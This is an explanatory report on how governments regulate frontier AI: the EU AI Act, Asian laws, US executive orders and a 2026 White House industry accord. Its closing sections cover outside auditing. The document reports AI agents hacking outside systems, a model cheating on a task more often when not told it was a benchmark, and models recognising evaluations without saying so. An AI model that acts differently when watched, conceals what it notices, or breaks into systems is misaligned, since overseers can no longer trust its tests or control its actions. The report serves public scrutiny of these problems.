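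### How the act came to cover frontier models

The Commission's 2021 proposal was a poor fit for models like those behind ChatGPT. It would have required a provider to have a high-risk system certified for a specific purpose, such as ranking job applicants. But a general-purpose model can write a poem, screen applicants or look for flaws in software, and its developer may not know what customers will do with it.

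ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still forming their positions. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), national governments agreed on their position that December, and the European Parliament confirmed its own in June 2023. Parliament wanted duties for "foundation models", the usual term at the time for large general-purpose models.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, tried to stop the EU from making its rules for foundation models binding. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Developers would have had to publish model cards describing each model's abilities and limits. TechInformed, citing Reuters, quotes the three governments' argument that the risks "lie in the application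 of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had also pressed for lighter rules.

The argument for regulating only the uses of AI works well for hiring software, which does harm only when an employer uses it on applicants. It works less well for a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the model has that dangerous ability before anyone builds a product with it. Regulating only uses would also have left small companies responsible for the safety of products built on models they could not inspect.

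The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, and the act became law in 2024. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission, test their models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

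*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher. According to May 2026 estimates in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, three models were known to be above California's threshold and about fifteen more were above the European one. Both counts may be too low, since many companies don't disclose how much computation they use. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which partly answers Newsom's objection that size alone is a poor guide to danger.

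The general structure of the EU's AI Act came before company safety frameworks, but its chapter on frontier models came after the first of them. CSIS notes that the negotiators used President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a benchmark for their compute threshold. By then the White House pledges and Anthropic's first policy also existed.

### Turning company frameworks into proof of compliance

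The act describes the duties for frontier models in broad terms. The Commission's AI Office organised the writing of a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and independent experts finished it in July 2025 after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signing is voluntary. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a company that follows the code is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the act. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties but must convince the AI Office in some other way that it has met them.

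The code is a form of co-regulation. Under its chapter on safety and security, a signatory writes and applies a framework similar to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but must also send it to the AI Office, along with a report on each model that explains why the company thinks releasing it is safe. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found the code aligned closely with the frameworks companies had already published.

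The code is more demanding than California's SB 53 in several ways. It covers threats to fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories must report serious incidents even if they kill no one and cause less than $1 billion in damage. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, including harm to property or the environment.

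The code also requires outside evaluators, which the act does not. Companies objected that this went beyond the law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the group working on technical safeguards, replied that they should not "grade their own homework". The final text lets a company go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable experts. The second exception may cover many cases while qualified evaluators are scarce.

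*Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated), a paper on AI governance, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the code's first signatories. Amazon and Mistral also signed. Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta was still bound by the act, so its refusal was a much smaller protest than ignoring a voluntary framework would have been.

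The experts who wrote the code listed collusion between AI systems among the risks, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out. A year later, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents organised an attack through a message board. The code might not have covered that attack, because the act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the attack. California's law reaches further in principle, since it also covers internal use.

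CSIS attributes the similarities between European and American rules largely to the same people working on both. Bengio supported SB 1047 in California before joining the European project. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the California Report, was a vice-chair of the European group on transparency. The same few companies also lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic. This overlap is a good reason not to count the European and American laws as independent evidence about self-regulation.

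### What can the AI Office do?

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to fix problems or reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the highest fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

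In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was approaching a rate of $65 billion a year. A fine of 3% of that amount would be $1.95 billion, nearly two thousand times California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53. A penalty that large could deter a company even if the chance of detection was low. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

It is less clear whether the AI Office can detect violations. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers, another for complaints from companies that build on general-purpose models, and a panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The panel had only recently held its first meeting, a year after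 the duties took effect, so the EU was still assembling the expertise to use the strong legal powers it had given its regulator early on.

Meanwhile the EU delayed much of the original act. Companies were due to comply with the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. Standards bodies had begun work on them in May 2023. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, the AI Omnibus, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that Parliament and the national governments approved it in June 2026. Companies now have until December 2027 to comply, or August 2028 if the AI is part of a product that other safety laws already regulate.

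The package did not delay the rules for frontier models, and in some respects it strengthened the AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office now has sole responsibility for supervising products, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, work that national authorities would otherwise have shared. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

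The Commission designed the act around high-risk uses, but those rules have yet to take effect, while the rules for general-purpose models, which three governments tried to replace with self-regulation in 2023, are already enforceable. The delay to the high-risk rules supports a common argument for voluntary frameworks, that legislators can't write good technical rules for a technology before anyone knows how to measure compliance. The Code of Practice partly avoided this problem by starting from what companies already did.

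### Why Britain and Japan chose lighter rules

The British government considered many of the same risks and decided to wait. In a March 2023 White Paper, it set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The medicines regulator would deal with medical AI, for example, and the data protection authority with personal data. The government chose not to put the principles into law at first because it thought rigid rules written in haste could hold back innovation and soon be out of date.

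In February 2024 the British government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation to deal with AI's risks, but it wanted to understand those risks better first. The Labour government elected that July promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Britain therefore disagreed with the EU more about when to legislate than about whether companies could be trusted to regulate themselves indefinitely.

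Britain spent the time building expertise. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute had been testing models for years before the EU's scientific panel first met. But it has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with the companies. The EU had stronger legal powers but fewer evaluators.

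Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but mainly to promote the technology. Officials worried that the country was falling behind in developing and using AI, and they said they wanted to make Japan the easiest place in the world to do both. A government panel had advised limiting new legal duties to risks that companies' voluntary efforts could not deal with. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, would cover much of the rest.

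The Japanese law asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights, then give guidance, but it sets no fines. Japanese officials and the European Commission both knew that many people distrusted AI, and both thought this was slowing its adoption. The Commission concluded that people would trust only enforceable rules, while Japan's government hoped that guidelines and official advice would reassure them at a lower cost to companies. Neither had much direct evidence about which approach would work better. Japan also had less to regulate because it has few frontier developers of its own.

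### South Korea's binding act and China's early controls

South Korea's National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2024, merging 19 bills. The law's stated aims are to protect people's rights and dignity and to make the country more competitive. It supports the industry, but also requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must also assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to safety incidents.

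South Korea's act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is binding like the EU's, but it gives companies much less financial reason to comply. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), roughly a fiftieth of California's. The responsible ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adjust.

The Chinese government never relied on self-regulation to the same extent. It introduced binding rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, for synthetic images and audio in January 2023, and for generative AI services that August. The generative AI rules require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if they offer the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites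 people to overthrow the state. The government's stated reasons include national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the technology.

These controls are strict, but they mainly govern what AI tells the public. They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. For catastrophic risks, Chinese authorities have relied more on guidance. A governance framework that a national standards committee updated in September 2025 discusses the possible loss of human control over AI, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. The government put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the 2025 plan.

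## Why has the United States federal government kept to voluntary agreements?

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required frontier developers to tell federal officials when they trained a very large model and to hand over the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has passed no frontier safety law to replace it. Since September 2026, the main federal instrument has been an agreement that six companies signed at the White House, with no penalties for breaking it.

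### Four executive orders

The Biden administration never presented voluntary pledges as sufficient. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which announced the pledges of July 2023, promised that the administration would follow them with an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The administration issued the order three months later, but Congress never passed such legislation.

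A president can't create duties for companies without some existing legal power. Biden's executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to report their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of attacking the model to find dangers. The reasoning was that officials could not judge a threat to national security if only the developer had the evidence. The order did not let officials block a release, and the next president could cancel it because it was not a law passed by Congress.

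Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement that described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and made American "global AI dominance" the goal. He objected to the burden of government rules, but did not argue that the companies' own safety frameworks were good enough.

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. He argued that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and that one state's law could end up governing the whole country. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, and New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act that month.

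The fourth order, in June 2026, was called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. By then the administration had become more worried about what the models could do. It planned to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, test frontier models before their public release. In its response, *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, called government oversight long overdue but thought that testing a few "frontier" models in a laboratory would miss much of the harm AI does once people use it.

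Others complained that the policy was secretive. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* finds an "accountability vacuum" in the June order and suggests that officials publish the level of computing or ability that triggers a review, even if they keep the tests themselves classified. Export controls on computer hardware already set similar public limits on measures such as processor speed.

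That same month the government ordered two of Anthropic's models off the market. In the summer of 2026, federal officials were prepared to examine a model and even force its withdrawal, but they had not published clear rules about when they would do either.

### The accord of September 2026

The summer's security incidents and calls from several chief executives to slow down put pressure on Trump to do more. On 29 September he met the heads of the industry and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

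Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's signatories: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection were among the first seven companies to make pledges in 2023, but they did not sign the accord.

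The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and contains four commitments. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

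The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The table combines the account in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) with the White House's wording in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

| Commitment | What the companies agreed in December | What has no deadline |
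|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Any controls beyond the minimum |
| Internal checking team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its first findings |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Fixing what the committee finds |

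These are mostly deadlines for setting up an organisation. A company could meet all of them before an auditor had examined any models. But unlike most earlier promises, they are specific enough for outsiders to check. If a company has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day, it will be hard to argue about what the commitment meant.

The commitments also address governance, where Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks furthest behind the best existing practice. The accord combines internal audit, external audit and board oversight. Large American companies already have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with an outside auditor and an independent audit committee on the board.

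Financial auditors, however, check a company's accounts against standards that someone else wrote. Under the accord, each company will check its models against its own "minimum internal standards", and it must hire the auditor a month before those standards are due. The auditor might help to improve them, but the company could also choose both the auditor and the test. Audits of vague safety frameworks have much the same problem. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, which may help.

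Executives may also ignore the internal team. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who could see the danger but lacked the authority to make executives act. A new internal team with no power to stop a test could end up in the same position. The board committee might help, since it should hear directly from the team and the auditors, although OpenAI's history shows that a board can have trouble overruling its chief executive.

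### What happens if a company breaks the accord?

The accord creates no fines, and no official is responsible for punishing breaches. Trump called it "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, described the commitments as "voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nobody announced a way to enforce them, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

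Trump created a task force to follow up. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead the group, which Trump called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that it had adopted a charter. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it, and the FTC's Andrew Ferguson is one of three vice chairs. The task force got the companies to accept dates within about two months, so a body without formal powers can evidently achieve something while the president is paying attention.

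A company that broke its commitments might still face legal action indirectly. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor would risk a case. California can also fine a company for not following the accord's controls if the company has written them into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. The accord would then get part of its legal force from the kind of state law that Trump has tried to remove. But neither route helps if a company openly withdraws from the accord.

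The signatories disagree about what the accord will lead to. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg also called it a start. The accord's text allows for both views, since it includes a statement that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but no date or condition for doing so.

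### The case for leaving it to the companies

On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. This approach rests on the belief that the United States is in a race with China and that rules would slow it down. That belief is reasonable up to a point, but how much a rule slows a company down depends heavily on the rule. Reporting a serious incident takes up some lawyers' time, while a cap on research, like the one in California's SB 27, could erase much of a company's lead.

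Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to supervise the companies because the models are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. Any government inspector would face this difficulty, but it is an odd reason to prefer the accord, which relies on outside auditors who would face it too, with less legal power to demand access.

His main argument was that companies have every reason to be careful: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." They would therefore police one another, while the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA dealt with people who misused the models. This argument works for failures that would ruin a company's own business, but less well when people outside the company bear most of the harm.

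The amount companies would have to pay is also uncertain. Duball reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws would apply to harm done by chatbots. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may settle whether a company can escape liability because its agents acted on their own. The plaintiffs argue that it can't. Until courts decide such cases, companies have only a vague idea of what carelessness would cost them. The accord also gives them little means of policing one another, because the auditors' reports go to each company's own board, and a company that suspects a rival of cutting corners has no right to see the rival's audit.

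Johnson gave more practical reasons for not legislating. He said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the work of a House task force, which had published principles and possible legislation, and that consensus was "elusive". Rapid change is a fair reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but it applies much less to duties such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers or letting inspectors in, which don't depend on how a model works. The lack of consensus may explain more, because the accord needed only a meeting, while a law needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, and Trump opposed one.

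Some people outside the government also defended the approach. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. The article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, uses the accord's other name. Londono also thinks the accord leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This reservation carries some weight because the institute usually opposes regulation.

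An essay in City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures. It cites a writer who complained in The Atlantic in 1881 that the railroads had outgrown the government, and argues that important new technologies always become political. The comparison could undermine the essay's case, because six years after that complaint Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads.

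### Whose interests do the checks serve?

Two articles from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue for more than self-regulation. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, focuses on making AI companies take decisions in the public interest.

This is a different test from the accord's. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls all work as designed, even if the company designed them to accept a risk the public would refuse. The board committee doesn't solve this, because directors of an American company owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. Directors who are independent of management still don't represent the public, even at companies that have given them a wider public mission.

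In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, written in July before the accord, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) complain that political and industry leaders have swung between letting the industry regulate itself and requiring strict approval before release. They want Congress to act quickly on rules that are international in scope and give a voice to civil society and to people AI affects. They argue that many Americans distrust AI and that only legislation can restore their trust. The European Commission made much the same prediction when it rejected a voluntary label, and the prediction is equally hard to test in both cases. Trust also matters less than safety here, because a law could reassure people without protecting them.

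Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the harm would take "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. The accord provides none of these, though Amodei and others hope that regular meetings will eventually help change that race.

### Standards without a White House regulator

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to federal regulation even though he wants much tougher checks. Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, written twelve days before the accord, Gadinis (2026) takes the post as a warning about who would control a federal regulator.

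For most of the twentieth century, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from being fired for political reasons. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. He applies this to the main proposals in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency was in place. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted an office that could block a model's release. The Treasury wanted an AI version of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, reporting to a Treasury official. Under each plan, the president could fire the official in charge at will. AI companies have reason to worry that such an official might approve a friendly company's model and hold up a critic's. According to Gadinis, Amodei, Altman and Musk have all said they want rules but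 fear the regulator.

Gadinis's alternative starts from what the companies already do. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a way around all its safeguards and published the result. Gadinis argues that the companies lack an independent party to confirm that they followed their own procedures, and a written standard to measure them against. California had just created a register of AI auditors, but it was unclear what standard they would apply.

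He would copy the accountants' solution. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. From 2001 the members of a new board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board but not over its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. A similar board for AI could write rules for independent auditors to apply, and no president could dictate the result.

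The general structure of the EU's AI Act came before the companies' frontier frameworks, so Gadinis is overstating when he writes that the act copied their own system almost intact. His description fits the later Code of Practice much better.

Accounting standards also depend on government pressure. The international standards body reformed itself because the SEC could withhold its approval. Companies follow accounting standards because securities law requires audited accounts, and after Enron collapsed in 2001 even though its auditor had approved its books, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. An AI standards board would need similar pressure, which in Washington would again come from someone the president can fire. California or the European Union could instead apply that pressure by requiring companies to meet the board's standard. International accounting rules spread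 even though the United States never adopted them for its own companies.

The other weakness is that the White House can intervene even without an agency. The government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June without a specialised AI regulator, and Gadinis mentions that Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July only after federal officials had approved. A regulator bound by published criteria, whose decisions a court could review, might give companies more protection from a president than they have now, even if the president could fire its head. Gadinis's argument about the standards is stronger, because it makes sense for the people who write them to be hard to fire, whoever enforces them.

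### What would replace the state laws?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also deliberately preempt state law by forbidding states to regulate a subject. It can set federal rules as a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which does not. Companies that want one set of rules for the whole country need a ceiling.

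Supporters of federal preemption have a reasonable case. A frontier developer trains one model for everybody and can't easily build a separate version for California, so the strictest large state may in effect regulate the whole country, including people who can't vote in its elections. The federal government also has the classified information needed to judge some national security threats. But preemption without a federal standard would leave companies with only their own policies and pledges to follow.

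In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later attempts have been more modest. One draft bill would suspend, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models. A broadly worded ban could also remove the many state laws that deal with chatbots or automated decisions about jobs and loans, although these have little to do with frontier safety.

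In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Policy Press describes it as an attempt to fill the gap left by Trump's June order, with requirements for transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. The draft would go further than California's SB 53, from which the state legislature had cut mandatory audits. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders. Neither had become law by the time the companies signed the accord, and Duball described Congress as being at an impasse.

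OpenAI published a plan the day after Trump's June order, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the plan's three parts. Congress would write the content of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". CAISI would become the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. Federal agencies would prepare for AI-related dangers in computing, biology and cybersecurity.

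This is a notable concession from OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. Its proposal would give the whole country binding rules, and a stronger CAISI could provide the technical expertise that state agencies lack. OpenAI would build on the existing frameworks, as the drafters of the state laws did.

The three state laws predate the Hugging Face attack, which exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. A federal law that copied SB 53 as it stood in June would have the same gap, and if it also barred states from setting stricter rules, California could not close it. AB 1's embedded evaluators and 24-hour reporting deadline would then probably be impossible unless Congress adopted them itself. Congress is unlikely to update a frontier safety law every year, given that it has not passed one since 2023.

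Congress could avoid some of this by setting a minimum standard that states could exceed, or by having the preemption expire unless Congress renewed the federal standard. The draft bill's three-year limit would have a similar effect, but three years is a long time in an industry whose first safety frameworks are only slightly older than that.

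## Can an outsider see and judge what an AI company is building?

The White House accord relies on auditors, California's law on published reports, and the EU's AI Act on an office that can demand information. All three depend on outsiders being able to judge how dangerous a frontier model is. But the developer holds most of the evidence, and often even the developer can't judge the danger.

### Waiting for evidence

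A frontier developer knows much more about its model than an outsider does, which economists call information asymmetry. It knows how it trained the model, which test results it left unpublished and what its staff use the model for. Forcing a company to disclose such things can help a great deal. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone trained in statistics could assess it if it were disclosed. Rost argues that disclosure helps much less with frontier models, because they may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Even with complete training records, an inspector might then not know how a model behaves outside tests.

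Legislators therefore have to decide while important facts are missing, the evidence dilemma described in the California Report. A 2023 statute that only required companies to test how chatbots answer dangerous questions, for example, would not have covered agents that break into other companies' computers. But waiting is also risky. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in the year after SB 53 passed, some previously hypothetical risks were documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws.

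California's legislators designed SB 53 to produce the missing evidence, but it will do so only if the published frameworks are detailed enough to compare and officials can identify the important incident reports. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how to meet both conditions.

Critics think the legislative process is too slow. Agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and California's legislators introduced a bill to widen the reporting duty that December. If the bill passes in 2027 as an ordinary statute, it will take effect in January 2028, about eighteen months after the attack. By comparison, Anthropic went from Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months.

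Legislators could save time by writing duties in advance that take effect only when a model reaches a certain level of danger, much like the companies' own capability thresholds. These duties would place little burden on companies if no model reached that level. But the rule would work only if the test for that level were reliable and someone outside the company could confirm the result.

### One claim, four levels of access

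If a company says its new model gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon, how much of that claim an outsider can verify depends on their access.

Someone with only the published report can check which tests the company describes and whether its conclusion follows from the results. They might notice that the company tested written answers but never ran a laboratory trial. But they can't tell whether it left out a worse result or stopped testing too soon.

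Anyone with an account can question the released model. A single seriously helpful answer would disprove the claim, but refusals are much weaker evidence for it. If 1,000 attempts to trick the model all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than 0.3% of the time. At a 0.3% success rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still expect three successes, and might know tricks the tester had not tried. The refusals may also come from filters around the model rather than a lack of knowledge, which matters if someone steals the weights or a filter stops working.

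METR often works with a little more than this. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, it could send requests to the model, and it got some information from Anthropic through a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on tasks with verifiable results. METR based that judgment partly on what Anthropic had told it, and for a fuller picture it referred readers to a later study that used much more internal information.

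Testers can also run out of difficult tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tested could solve. To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers need a relevant task that the model fails, and such tasks become harder to write as models improve.

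A third-party auditor with internal access could test the biological claim on a version of the model without filters, read the unpublished results, and check that the filters cover every product. Documents alone might not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. Even a thorough audit describes the company only at the time of the visit, and the company could retrain the model a week later.

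An evaluator who stays inside an AI company could watch staff run biology tests, hear which results they disagreed about and ask for anything that was missing. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees this kind of access. They have company equipment, workspace in its offices and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

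An outsider's requests can lead a developer to find incidents it had missed, as Anthropic had already seen. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material to share with METR in August discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. A law that requires a developer to report what it knows can't uncover incidents the developer has overlooked in its own records.

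Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as severe. No team of people could read that many transcripts, so outside evaluators will also need AI to review the evidence, and that AI may be made by the developer they are evaluating.

An embedded evaluator still could not prove that the model gives no serious help, but could report that competent people had looked hard and found none, which may be all the company itself knows.

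### What does it mean when a model suspects a test?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

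Every case behind the figure was a test, so it doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. Nor does it show that the model was certain, that its suspicion changed its behaviour or that it was trying to deceive anyone. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of ordinary conversations, its behaviour in tests might still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but if it did so in only 5% of them, it could behave well in tests and badly almost everywhere else. An evaluator needs to know how often the model suspects a test, both in tests and in ordinary use, and how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

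There is some early evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and telling a model about a test is different from letting it work that out. Still, an evaluator who saw only the 7% result would have thought the model much more honest than it was without the line.

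According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

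Reading what models write does not reliably show whether they have identified an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

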